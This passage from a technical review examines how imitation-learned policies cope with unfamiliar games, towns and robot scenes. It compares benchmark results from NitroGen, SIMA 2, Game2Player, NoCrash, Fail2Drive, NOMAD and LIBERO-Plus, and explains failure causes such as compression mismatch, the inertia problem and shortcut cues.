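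The pattern suggests that the policy carries over what many games have in common. In most 3D action games, the left stick moves the character, the right stick turns the camera, and a player fights by keeping the enemy in view, dodging its attacks and striking back. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the training hours, so NitroGen trained on about 14,000 hours of this kind of play. The policy has to learn any mechanic unique to the new game from the new recordings. Magne and colleagues similarly attribute the roguelike's smaller gain to its viewpoint and rules being less common in the data. The training data is also less varied than a total of a thousand games suggests, because fifteen of them supply more than 1,000 hours each, together over a third of all the hours.

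This conclusion rests on only two games, and the relative gain depends on how well the comparison network did. If it already completed most of the game-specific tasks, there was little left to improve. The experiment measures how much pretraining helps once 30 hours of play from the new game are available, not how well NitroGen would play a held-out game zero-shot.

### An outside test

In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested NitroGen and Yue and colleagues' Open P2P on two sets of tasks that neither model's developers had chosen. The first was 300 Minecraft tasks, with eight attempts at each, and the second was GameWorld, which has 170 tasks in 34 browser games. For comparison, they also tested Qwen3.5, a family of general models for images and text, both as released and after imitation training on 16 hours of human play from 172 games.

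| Model | Success in Minecraft | Success in GameWorld |
|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Open P2P | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as released | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after imitation | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, as released | 7.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, after imitation | 23.4% | 15.5% |

NitroGen failed all 2,400 Minecraft attempts, and Open P2P succeeded in seven. The design of the test partly explains NitroGen's result. Each task is given as an instruction, such as to fight a spider, and NitroGen can't take instructions. Its training data also come from people playing with a gamepad. Even a policy that moved around Minecraft competently would score close to zero if it couldn't take instructions. Open P2P does accept text, so its low score is harder to attribute to the test.

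The same 16 hours of demonstrations tripled the larger Qwen model's score in Minecraft but barely changed the smaller one's. Some of the demonstrations were Minecraft recordings made for VPT, so the larger model improved at a game it had seen in training. In the browser games, imitation added only two or three percentage points to either model's score. Ouyang and colleagues then let both models practise in other, purpose-built games, which raised their Minecraft scores to about 40%.

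### SIMA 2 in two unfamiliar games

An agent that understands requests can be tested more fairly on a new game. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes such an agent, trained on seven commercial games and three research environments. It watches the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. Its 2024 predecessor, SIMA 1, learned the meaning of instructions from scratch, using notes attached to recorded play. SIMA 2 instead starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a general model that already understands text and images. The team trained it first to imitate human players, then with reinforcement learning in the training environments.

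The SIMA Team kept Minecraft and ASKA, a survival game about a Viking village, out of both stages. The team used 50 Minecraft tasks, each with 15 different starting worlds. ASKA first went on sale in June 2024, so Gemini's training data was less likely to include much about it.

SIMA 1 completed only two of the 50 kinds of Minecraft task, digging up dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed 26. That figure counts every kind of task SIMA 2 could do at all, so its success rate could be much lower than 52%. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object beside it. It failed to find a campfire, although it had seen campfires in its training games, where they looked different. SIMA 2 looked around, saw something in the distance that might be a campfire, walked over and stopped there.

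To judge how hard the tasks were, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played Minecraft or ASKA. On their first attempts, with written notes on the controls, they completed about 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% of 25 ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team conclude that the agent's initial ability is approaching that of a human newcomer, but caution against relying heavily on the comparison. Most of the human failures came from running out of time, while the agent failed because it searched badly.

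The comparison also measures people's play when they know the game least. After two or three tasks, they had learned the game's mechanics and layout, and the SIMA Team could no longer treat them as newcomers. SIMA 2's recordings of a game improve its play only if someone trains it on them. On a separate set of ASKA tasks, it initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter, and practice in the game later raised its success rate greatly.

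It is also unclear how new the games were. ASKA has different menus, graphics and rules from Valheim, one of the training games, but both are Viking survival games in which players gather wood, build shelters and fight. The SIMA Team therefore also tried The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions, and worked out how to use the device from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. This was a demonstration without a success rate, but it shows one way in which reading helps in a new game, since the controls are often described in on-screen text.

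SIMA 2 differs from SIMA 1 in its starting model, its data and its use of reinforcement learning. Any of these could have helped in the held-out games, so its results can't be credited to imitation alone. General knowledge was not enough either, since Gemini models without training on gameplay could presumably recognise a campfire but couldn't reliably walk to one. Even in the ten training environments, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts.

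### Game-TARS and the choice of score

ByteDance's Game-TARS, another general model, was trained on over 20,000 hours of gameplay mixed with ordinary text and image data. Wang, Li and colleagues tested it on four browser games it had not trained on: a race, a jumping game, an endless run and a flying game. It beat human newcomers in the jumping and flying games and came close to them in the other two. It also outscored the general models of the time, including GPT-5, on nearly all of the four maps tested in VizDoom, a shooter based on the 1993 game Doom.

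The browser games paused while Game-TARS was computing, so it had unlimited time to react. The reported scores were its best from at least five runs, compared with the best score among at least four people. Taking the best run hides unreliability, because a policy that finishes a level in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of finishing it at least once in five ($1-0.8^5\approx0.67$). The scores show that Game-TARS can play these games at a newcomer's level, but not how often it does.

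An experiment in Minecraft, which was in the training data, is more informative about transfer. When trained only on recordings of Minecraft, the agent completed 42% of tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens (the small units into which the model breaks text and images) from other games raised this to 65%, and adding general image data and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore found, as Magne and colleagues did in a different kind of experiment, that training on some games can help an agent play another. They increased the variety and quantity of the data together, so we can't tell which of the two helped.

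### Fifty held-out games

*Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports the largest zero-shot test so far. The researchers used AI agents to turn 568 existing web games into environments, each with written tasks and a measure of progress read from the game's internal state. They kept 50 games for testing and collected 307 hours of play in the rest. Most of the examples came from small programs that a coding agent had written for each game, and the others from a general model playing from screenshots.

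They then trained Qwen3.5-9B by imitation only, giving more weight to the actions just before a rise in progress. Unlike SIMA 2, this model had no reinforcement learning on games, and unlike NitroGen, it had no further training on the test games. "Progress" in the table is how far the player got towards the goal, averaged over the 50 games.

| Player | Progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| People, first time in each game | 69.4% | 51.8% |
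| GPT-6.1 Sol, as released | 62.7% | 39.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, as released | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Game2Player-9B | 31.2% | 15.0% |
| Player-1-9B | 19.0% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, as released | 14.3% | 5.2% |
| GameScaling-9B | 9.6% | 3.1% |

Imitation more than doubled the model's progress in games it had never seen and nearly tripled the share of tasks it completed. Progress also rose from 30.0% to 53.1% on GameWorld, which shares no games with the training set. These results are the clearest evidence here that cloning play in many games can help a model play a new one without training on it. Even so, the model failed 85% of the held-out tasks. Jiang and colleagues don't compare these scores with scores on the training games, so the size of the generalisation gap is unknown.

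The model learned skills that resemble NitroGen's common skills. In one held-out platform game, the distance the character runs and jumps depends mainly on how long the player holds a key. Before the imitation training, a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, chose a holding time for 1% of its key presses and got 12% of the way to the goal. Afterward it chose one for 47% and got 92% of the way. In a brick-breaking game, the original version alternated between left and right and broke two bricks, while the trained version waited for the ball and broke 39. Both versions had the same written explanation of the controls. Some of the improvement is therefore skill at operating this test's interface, which pauses the game and accepts one action at a time. An experienced player also brings that kind of skill to a new game, but it would help less in a test with different controls.

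The kind of demonstration mattered as well as the number. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the 9B model reached 25.6% progress after training on 190,000 examples from the general model's play, and 20.1% after training on 1.37 million from the programs. On GameWorld, the model trained on the programs' examples did better, reaching 38.0% compared with 35.0% for the general model's play. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the general model's play matched the format of their own test, while the programs' precisely timed key presses carried over better to other games.

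GameScaling, another team's model that was also built by training Qwen3.5-9B on recorded play, did worse than the original Qwen3.5-9B. The likely reason, according to Ouyang and colleagues, is that training on gameplay erased much of the general ability a player needs to understand an unfamiliar game. When they tested GameScaling on ordinary text problems, its average score had dropped from 63% to under 20%.

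Large general models with no special training in these games scored about twice as high as Game2Player-9B. This looks very different from Gemini's 3.2% and 7.0% a year earlier, but the tests also differed. In this test, the game paused for as long as each model needed to compute, whereas the people played in real time. The result therefore doesn't show how well the large models would play at 20 actions per second, the speed required of Open P2P.

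### When the game is the same but the pixels are not

A policy can also fail in a game it has seen for hundreds of hours. Open P2P learned from more than 8,300 hours of human play and predicted recorded actions well, but at first it played badly. Yue and colleagues traced much of this to how they had stored the video.

The players' computers compressed each recording before uploading it, and the team then shrank every frame to 192 by 192 pixels for training. When the model plays, it also receives shrunken frames, but they come straight from the game without compression. Yue and colleagues recorded some uncompressed video, compressed copies of it in different ways, and compared the model's predictions on the original and the copies. The predictions differed considerably, especially with stronger compression, and were also affected by how the files encoded colour.

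A second fault was that the training software and the playing software used different functions to shrink the images. The results looked identical to a person, but the pixel values differed slightly, and this affected the policy's behaviour. Making both programs produce exactly the same pixels helped. The mismatch is a covariate shift that is present from the first frame, even though the game's levels, graphics and rules haven't changed. An open-loop test on stored video can't detect it, because the test frames were processed in the same way as the training frames. A team that tested the policy only in a new game could also mistake the fault for a failure to generalise.

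The remaining remedy was *data augmentation*, which means randomly altering the training images while keeping the recorded actions unchanged. Yue and colleagues shifted and blurred the images, changed their colours and added noise, so that the policy couldn't depend on exact pixel values. This greatly reduced the difference between the model's predictions on compressed and uncompressed frames, and it improved the model's play. With these fixes, the model could play parts of Doom, Quake and two Roblox games in real time. The largest version did best in blind comparisons, but the researchers were the judges and saw only the best of three runs.

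Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues at Electronic Arts had already studied augmentation for game agents in *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning* (2023). They compared ways of altering an agent's observations in several 3D environments and found them promising for situations close to the training data.

Wang, Li and colleagues extended the idea from images to controls. Their model had formed habits, such as pressing the space bar to jump even when the instructions named another key. They swapped keys at random in the recordings and described the new assignment in the instructions, so that the model had to read the instructions. They also multiplied all the mouse movements in a recording by a random factor. To aim correctly, the model had to look at how far its last few movements had turned the camera, and adjust.

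That requires a history of past actions, which brings back the copycat problem. In these recordings, more than 90% of actions repeated the one before. Wang, Li and colleagues halved the weight of an action each time it was repeated, so a key held for ten steps counted about as much as two separate actions. The model's accuracy on recorded play fell from 59% to 47%, but its success in Minecraft combat rose from 14.5% to 22.2%, with smaller gains in other tasks.

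Another problem was that small delays in the recording software placed each key press slightly later than the frame it belonged to. The character is therefore already turning in the frame where the policy has to predict the turn, and the policy can learn to infer the key press from the movement it caused. That cue is missing when the policy plays the game itself, because the character does not turn until the policy acts. Wang, Li and colleagues corrected the delay by tracking the mouse pointer on the screen and matching its path to the logged mouse movements.

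## Driving in unfamiliar towns and situations

Driving in a new town differs less from training than playing a new game does. The steering wheel still turns the car and a red light still means stop, so a driving policy's failures there can't be due to unfamiliar controls. Researchers have measured such failures mostly in CARLA, the simulator in which Wen and colleagues tested their keyframe weights, because they can repeat a drive as often as they like and crashes hurt nobody.

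### The NoCrash benchmark

An early CARLA benchmark counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination, even if it hit something on the way. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, introduced a stricter benchmark called NoCrash. A drive fails if the car runs out of time or has a collision that is more than minor, but running a red light does not end it. The policy attempts the same 25 drives on empty roads, in regular traffic, and in dense traffic with many pedestrians.

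A program with full access to the simulation's state supplied the demonstrations by driving in a town with 2.9 kilometres of road. The cloned policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next junction". Codevilla and colleagues tested it in that town and in a smaller one, in both familiar and new weather. The table gives success rates for their best policy, which was trained on ten hours of driving.

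| Traffic | Training town | Training town, new weather | New town | New town, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

In familiar weather, the policy's success rate fell by 31 percentage points on empty roads, 34 in regular traffic and 19 in dense traffic when it moved to the new town. The relative drops were 32%, 41% and 45%, so the generalisation gap in dense traffic was the smallest in percentage points but the largest in relative terms. Dense traffic also reduced success more than the new town did. In the training town, success fell from 97% on empty roads to 42% in dense traffic, so many of the policy's failures in the new town would probably have happened in the old one too.

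Oddly, the policy did much better on the new town's empty roads when the weather was also new. Codevilla and colleagues note that earlier researchers had seen the same thing, but they don't explain it. They state that success on empty roads falls by only 7% in a new environment, based on 97% in the training conditions and 90% in the new town with new weather. In the new town with the training weather, the relative fall is 32%.

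### The inertia problem

Some failed drives ended with the car standing still on a clear road. Suppose a demonstration includes a 30-second wait at a red light, recorded ten times a second. The car is stationary in about 300 frames and sets off in one of them. The rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate" matches the demonstration in all but one of those frames, and a policy that receives the car's speed as an input can learn it. If the car then stops for any reason, the policy doesn't accelerate again.

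This is the inertia problem, the version of the copycat problem in which the policy relies on the car's speed instead of its own previous action. Codevilla and colleagues counted a failed drive as an inertia failure if the car stood still, with no throttle, for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out.

The policy needs the car's speed as an input, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it and also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict speed. This makes the network more likely to pick up visual cues associated with speed, such as open road or a green light. In the new town with new weather, success rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still stopped and did not start moving again.

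More demonstrations made the problem worse. The next table compares policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving. The drives that ran out of time include those ended by the inertia problem.

| Test | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, no traffic | 97.3% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Training town, regular traffic | 83.3% | 87.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |
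| New town and weather, no traffic | 90.7% | 55.3% | 4.0% | 42.0% |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 6.0% | 28.0% |

Tests in the training town alone would have given little reason to prefer the smaller dataset. The traffic-light results there were even more misleading, because they favoured the larger one. The policy trained on 100 hours of data crossed on red 27% of the time in the training town, compared with 47% for the 10-hour policy. In the new town and weather, the 100-hour policy crossed on red 78% of the time, compared with 64% for the 10-hour policy.

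Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety. All 100 hours came from the same few streets, so the extra data mostly repeated steady driving and waiting. The policy also reacted better to the car models and colours most common in the recordings. This agrees with Mediratta and colleagues' finding that more play from the same 200 Procgen levels barely narrows the gap. But the collapse occurred only when the town and the weather were both new. In the new town with familiar weather, ten times the data raised the success rate from 66% to 72% on empty roads and barely changed it in traffic.

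Success also depended heavily on chance. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same network on the same data twelve times, changing only the random numbers that set its starting values and the order of the examples. They estimated that success in dense traffic could vary by up to 42% between runs. Starting from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs reduced the variation from 23% to 4% on empty roads, but only from 42% to 38% in dense traffic. Of two policies that differed only in their random numbers, one often ran into the car in front, and the other kept stopping when there was no danger and ran out of time.

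This is another case of underdetermination, like the example of the two benches. It also makes comparisons between methods less reliable, because the margins of a few points in the NoCrash results come from repeating the tests, not the training. The finding that extra data did harm is better supported, since Codevilla and colleagues also got their best results with 10 hours of data in most tests when they averaged over four training runs.

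### Changing one thing at a time

A new town changes the road layout, the buildings and the light at once, so when an agent scores lower there, it's unclear which change caused the drop. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) tests one change at a time, using 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres, in a large CARLA town. The two routes in a pair have the same location, road and traffic. One uses standard CARLA conditions, and the other adds or alters one element, for example by having a zebra walk across the road instead of a pedestrian.

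The altered routes cover 17 kinds of scenario that standard CARLA lacks. Gerstenecker and colleagues ran seven learned drivers three times on every route. They also ran a program that drives by hand-written rules.

| Driver | Success, standard | Success, altered | Drop in percentage points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
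| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

On average the learned drivers lost 22.8% of their success rate, or 15 percentage points. Orion had the smallest gap of the seven, but it succeeded less often on the altered routes than the four drivers below it in the table. PlanT 2.0 had the largest gap, and its failures can't come from misreading an image, because it doesn't use a camera and gets the true position of every object from the simulator.

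For the four learned drivers that did best on the standard routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0), Gerstenecker and colleagues broke the results down by type of change. They used a combined score, the harmonic mean of the success rate $SR$ and a driving score $DS$ that also reflects infractions:

$$HM=\frac{2\cdot DS\cdot SR}{DS+SR}$$

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low.

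| What the altered route requires | Example | Average relative fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks in the opposite lane | 4.4% |
| Slowing or stopping for something that looks different | An animal in place of a pedestrian | 7.2% |
| Steering round something that looks different | Roadworks without the usual warning sign | 33.6% |
| Behaving in an unfamiliar way | Waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |

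The drivers coped fairly well with the first two types. Three of the four were unaffected by snow or stickers on a stop sign. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far back, so its rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. When animals crossed the road, HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, which have long legs somewhat like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

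### Cones, signs and a painted road

The roadworks tests give the most direct evidence of shortcuts. When the main warning sign was missing, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed but the sign remained, although its input included the sign's exact position. In the demonstrations, signs and cones always accompanied the obstruction, so a policy could learn to change lanes in response to either one without learning that it can't drive through a solid object. PlanT 2.0 also swerved to avoid a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, perhaps because the mailbox stood where a cone would have been.

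The 100 pairs cover 17 kinds of scenario, so each of these figures comes from only a few routes. But the same weakness appeared with other obstacles. When unfamiliar objects blocked the lane, the four drivers' combined scores were between 11 and 23, even where the objects were large and plainly visible to the camera and the laser scanner.

Scores fell most when the demonstrations didn't contain the right response. In standard CARLA, a car can always get round an obstacle, so the demonstrations never showed an expert stopping to wait for the road to clear. In one test, trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road for 60 seconds, and PlanT 2.0's combined score fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In another, a few people walked along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo also generates descriptions of its driving, and these often said it was following a car or cyclist that wasn't there.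 It collided in 87% of these tests.

The most extreme test put a wall across the road, and most of the walls were printed with a life-size photograph of a road. All four drivers' combined scores fell from about 100 to 0. SimLingo adjusted its planned path to the road in the photograph and correctly identified a car in the picture. It tried to change lanes at a plain wall and crashed. TransFuser++ also hit the wall, but it has a laser scanner that measures distance directly, so the photograph alone doesn't explain the crash.

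### What the matched routes show

The location and traffic stay the same within a pair, so a fall in the score must come from the altered element or from chance. But the altered element can make a route harder as well as less familiar. The routes paired with the wall, the blocked road and the pedestrians in the lane have no obstacle, so the 53.6% fall combines the effect of novelty with the effect of adding an obstacle. The roadworks and animal tests replace a familiar problem with a similar but unfamiliar one, so they isolate novelty better.

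The rule-based program lost less than 2% of its success rate on the altered routes, so they are solvable. This isn't evidence that hand-written rules cope better with surprises, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the program to handle the new scenarios, and it reads the true state of the simulation. None of the learned drivers had been adapted to the new scenarios, and only PlanT 2.0 receives true positions.

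Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation because CARLA's images are only partly realistic. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. CARLA's traffic is also unrealistic. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, point out that CARLA and similar simulators usually move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded paths. These vehicles vary less than human drivers and don't adapt to the policy's behaviour as people would. A CARLA score therefore can't measure how often a policy would misjudge a real driver who hesitates or doesn't give way, or how often a situation like the blocked road occurs.

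### Choosing which turns to demonstrate

If missing situations cause many of these failures, developers can choose demonstrations by the situations they cover. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*, recommend this over collecting more hours of driving. They suggest scoring each recorded situation by its danger, how uncertain the current policy is about it, and how much it differs from the existing data. The score has to change as the policy improves, because a situation the policy has mastered adds little to its training.

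*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, September 2026) uses a simpler form of selection. CARLA's autopilot picks its turns at random, so ordinary recording gives no control over how often each turn appears. Kieto wrote a program that checks whether a car could turn left, turn right or go straight at the next junction from every starting point on the map. It places the car up to 25 centimetres off centre and up to 3 degrees off course, then lets the autopilot drive for 30 seconds. It keeps the recording only if the car made a turn that is still needed from that starting point.

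The 448 usable recordings came from two small towns and totaled about 3.3 hours of driving. The cloned policy, a small network with 1.36 million parameters, drove for hours on familiar and held-out routes without a collision. It also drove in a third town that was not in the recordings and had curved, multi-lane roads. It sometimes returned to the road after leaving it, although the recordings contained no examples of this. An earlier policy, trained on about seven minutes of driving, crashed in roughly one in ten runs.

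These are Kieto's observations from watching the policy drive, not counts over a fixed set of routes. The roads were empty, and the autopilot ignored traffic lights during the recordings. Kieto didn't compare selected and unselected demonstrations of the same total length, so the experiment doesn't show that the selection caused the improvement. The policy also had help that a real car might lack. It received points along the centre of the lane ahead, computed from the simulator's map and the car's exact position. The simulator drew these points into the camera image, both in the recordings and when the policy drove. Following them would work in any CARLA town, so the policy may have needed to learn little about unfamiliar roads.

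The demonstrations were also hard to balance. Although the recordings were deliberately chosen to include turns, 89% of the training examples showed straight driving, because a car spends most of a 30-second recording approaching and leaving the junction. The policy's error on right turns stayed about twice its error on straight driving.

### From Boston to Singapore

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used recordings of human drivers from real cities. In their main test, they moved a policy from Boston, where traffic keeps right, to Singapore, where it keeps left. The policy receives a simplified map of lanes and nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so the test leaves out differences in how the cities look. Each situation lasts nine seconds, and an attempt succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time. Each city had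 3,200 situations for training and 800 for testing.

The researchers first trained a policy for each city to imitate its human drivers, then tested both policies in both cities. They then adapted each policy to the other city with NOMAD, a method that uses no demonstrations from the new city. The NOMAD figures are averages over five training runs.

| Policy | Success in Boston | Success in Singapore |
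|---|---|---|
| Cloned from Boston drivers | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Cloned from Singapore drivers | 36.7% | 55.5% |
| Adapted from the other city by NOMAD | 86.4% | 92.3% |

The Boston policy's success rate fell by 13.5 percentage points in Singapore, a relative drop of 24%. The Singapore policy's fell by 18.8 points in Boston, a relative drop of 34%. But each policy also failed about 44% of the time in its own city. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to the small number of demonstrations, which leaves the policies open to compounding error. NOMAD raised success in Singapore from 42% to more than 90%, a gain much larger than the drop between cities, so it must also have fixed many failures that the change of city didn't cause.

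Some of the crashes happened because traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston. In one test in Boston, a car driven by the Singapore policy kept left and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. But the Boston policy's success rose only from 42.3% to 44.0% when Wang and colleagues mirrored the map of Singapore so that traffic kept right. Most of its failures there had other causes. It left the road in 36% of all attempts and ran out of time without an accident in 20.5%, while only 3.9% involved a collision. NOMAD also helped considerably when the policy moved from Boston to Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right.

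NOMAD works in three steps:

1. It builds a simulation of the new city from a map of its lanes, its speed limits and a rough figure for how dense the traffic is. A program places cars on the map and gives each a goal.
2. Copies of the cloned policy drive all the cars at once. This is *self-play*, a form of reinforcement learning that a later section covers. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.
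3. Training adjusts the policy to earn more points, while a penalty discourages it from straying too far from the way people drove in the first city.

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If $\pi^{0}$ is the cloned policy and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training, the divergence in a situation $o$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_{a}\pi^{0}(a\mid o)\,\ln\frac{\pi^{0}(a\mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid o)}$$

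The sum runs over the possible actions $a$. Suppose the Boston clone moves right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1. If the new policy has the same probabilities, the divergence is 0. If it reverses them, the divergence is 1.8, and if it cuts the probability of moving right to 0.01, the divergence is 3.8. Training subtracts 0.08 times the average divergence from the objective, so the policy can learn to act differently from the Boston clone, but only where doing so earns enough points to outweigh the penalty.

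Self-play in Singapore without the cloned policy produced cars that almost always reached their goals but moved less like human drivers. Self-play in Boston helped less when Wang and colleagues tested the policy in Singapore, so the policy needed to practise on the right map. Adding 3,200 demonstrations from Singapore brought only a modest further gain.

NOMAD is not zero-shot by the definition used here, because the policy trains on the new city's map before the test. It practices in simulation instead of learning from local demonstrations, which takes 72 hours on one high-end graphics processor. In the main tests, copies of the same policy also controlled the surrounding cars. When those cars replayed recorded human paths without reacting, success rates were lower, though still well above those of the unadapted policy. Wang and colleagues add that a map doesn't capture local driving customs,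 and that their simulation leaves out both perception and the physics of the car. The results therefore support map-based practice as a way to prepare a policy for a new city, but don't show that it could drive there safely.

### New cities on real roads

Developers have real cars, which these experiments lack, but they publish far less detail. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes how the British company drove one model through 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it. Wayve had no earlier data from about 13 of the cities (14%), and only those were strictly held-out environments. For another 47%, it had only sparse data from other companies. People supervised all 10,000 hours of driving, and the post doesn't report how often they had to take over. The drives therefore show that the model could operate in unfamiliar cities, but not how well. By February 2026, Wayve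 (2026) put the total at more than 500 cities in a single year.

An earlier Wayve result comes closer to measuring adaptation. After training on 500 hours of additional American data, collected over eight weeks, the company's model drove almost as well in the US as in Britain, according to Automotive World. Training on data from both countries worked better than training on local data alone, which suggests that some of what the model learned in Britain carried over. Early results in Germany were three times better than those from the first American tests. Wayve made these comparisons itself.

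Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, adapts its system to new cities where necessary. The company says it compares the system's driving in each new city with an established baseline, then refines it for local peculiarities, which are "becoming fewer with every city" (Waymo, 2025). Before opening in Denver, it made winter training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York (Quartz, 2026). It has also sent test vehicles to Tokyo to adapt the system to local traffic (The Robot Report, 2025). Waymo's driving in new cities is therefore mostly not zero-shot either, but the company has expanded quickly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened.

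Waymo calculates that over 270 million miles in five of its established areas (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco), its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that a learned driving system can work safely where its developer has prepared it. It does not measure how much performance falls in a new city, because these areas were not new to the system for most of those miles.

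The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting events they "have no script to handle". The article doesn't attribute these problems to imitation learning, and a fault in perception, mapping or hand-written rules could look the same to an onlooker.

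## Robotic manipulation when objects, cameras or rooms change

A gripper that closes ten centimetres from a cup picks up nothing, whereas a car that is ten centimetres out of place is usually still in its lane. A small change in the scene can therefore make a robot arm fail completely. In tests on a physical robot, researchers can easily change one thing in the scene and keep the rest the same, as Fail2Drive did in simulation.

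### One change at a time

In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Xie, Lee and colleagues tested a wheeled robot on picking a named object, such as a drinks can, off a cabinet top. Its policy had learned from more than 115,000 human demonstrations of 13 skills. The researchers shone coloured lamps on the scene, added unfamiliar objects, covered the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper, or turned the robot's head, which holds the camera. The robot made 12 attempts in each new setting. Each changed condition in the table combines two or three settings, so its result is based on 24 to 36 attempts.

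| What changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% |
| Background | 88.9% |
| Lighting | 83.3% |
| Surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| Table texture | 52.8% |
| Camera direction | 45.8% |

With so few attempts, the ranking of background, lighting and surrounding objects could be due to chance, but the drops of 39 percentage points for the table texture and 46 for the camera are too large to be chance. The same patterned paper did little harm on the wall but a great deal on the surface where the objects stood.

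This is partly because the recordings contained many different backgrounds, but the robot's head always pointed the same way. To compare the factors on more equal terms, Xie and colleagues built a simulator called Factor World, in which a program picks a new value for every factor in each training environment. New backgrounds, lighting and surrounding objects again reduced success less than new table textures and camera positions, even though the camera moved no more than 2.5 centimetres along any axis. New object textures reduced success about as much as new camera positions. The drop grew quickly as the range of camera positions widened. The largest drop in success fell from 40 percentage points with 5 training environments to less than 10 with 100.

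Demonstrations of other tasks helped too. Only 35% of the physical robot's demonstrations came from the test setting. The rest showed tasks such as opening a fridge or working a cereal dispenser. A policy trained without these additional demonstrations did about as well under familiar conditions but worse after the changes. Randomly cropping the training images also helped, most of all with new camera directions and table textures.

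### A benchmark that reuses its training scenes

Developers of robot policies now usually report a score on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which Lazzati and colleagues compared action chunks with delayed observations. LIBERO has 130 tasks, each with 50 human demonstrations. The usual test covers four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and LIBERO-10, which has longer tasks. Many models succeed in more than 95% of attempts.

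*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this score is misleading. A task consists of an instruction, a scene, some objects, their starting positions and a goal. The standard test changes only the starting positions from training, and by so little that a person can hardly see the difference. The score therefore measures performance under the mildest form of the first degree of novelty, a changed starting state in a familiar environment. A policy that had memorised one arm movement for each task could do well, much as the blindly replayed actions did in MountainCar, so a high score doesn't show that a policy looks for the object.

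In October 2025, two groups published stricter versions of LIBERO that can.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven kinds of change

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and model variants trained on ordinary LIBERO, changing one aspect of the test at a time. The table shows success rates for four of them. OpenVLA-OFT is a vision-language-action model that normally uses two cameras, one facing the scene and one on the robot's wrist.

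| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
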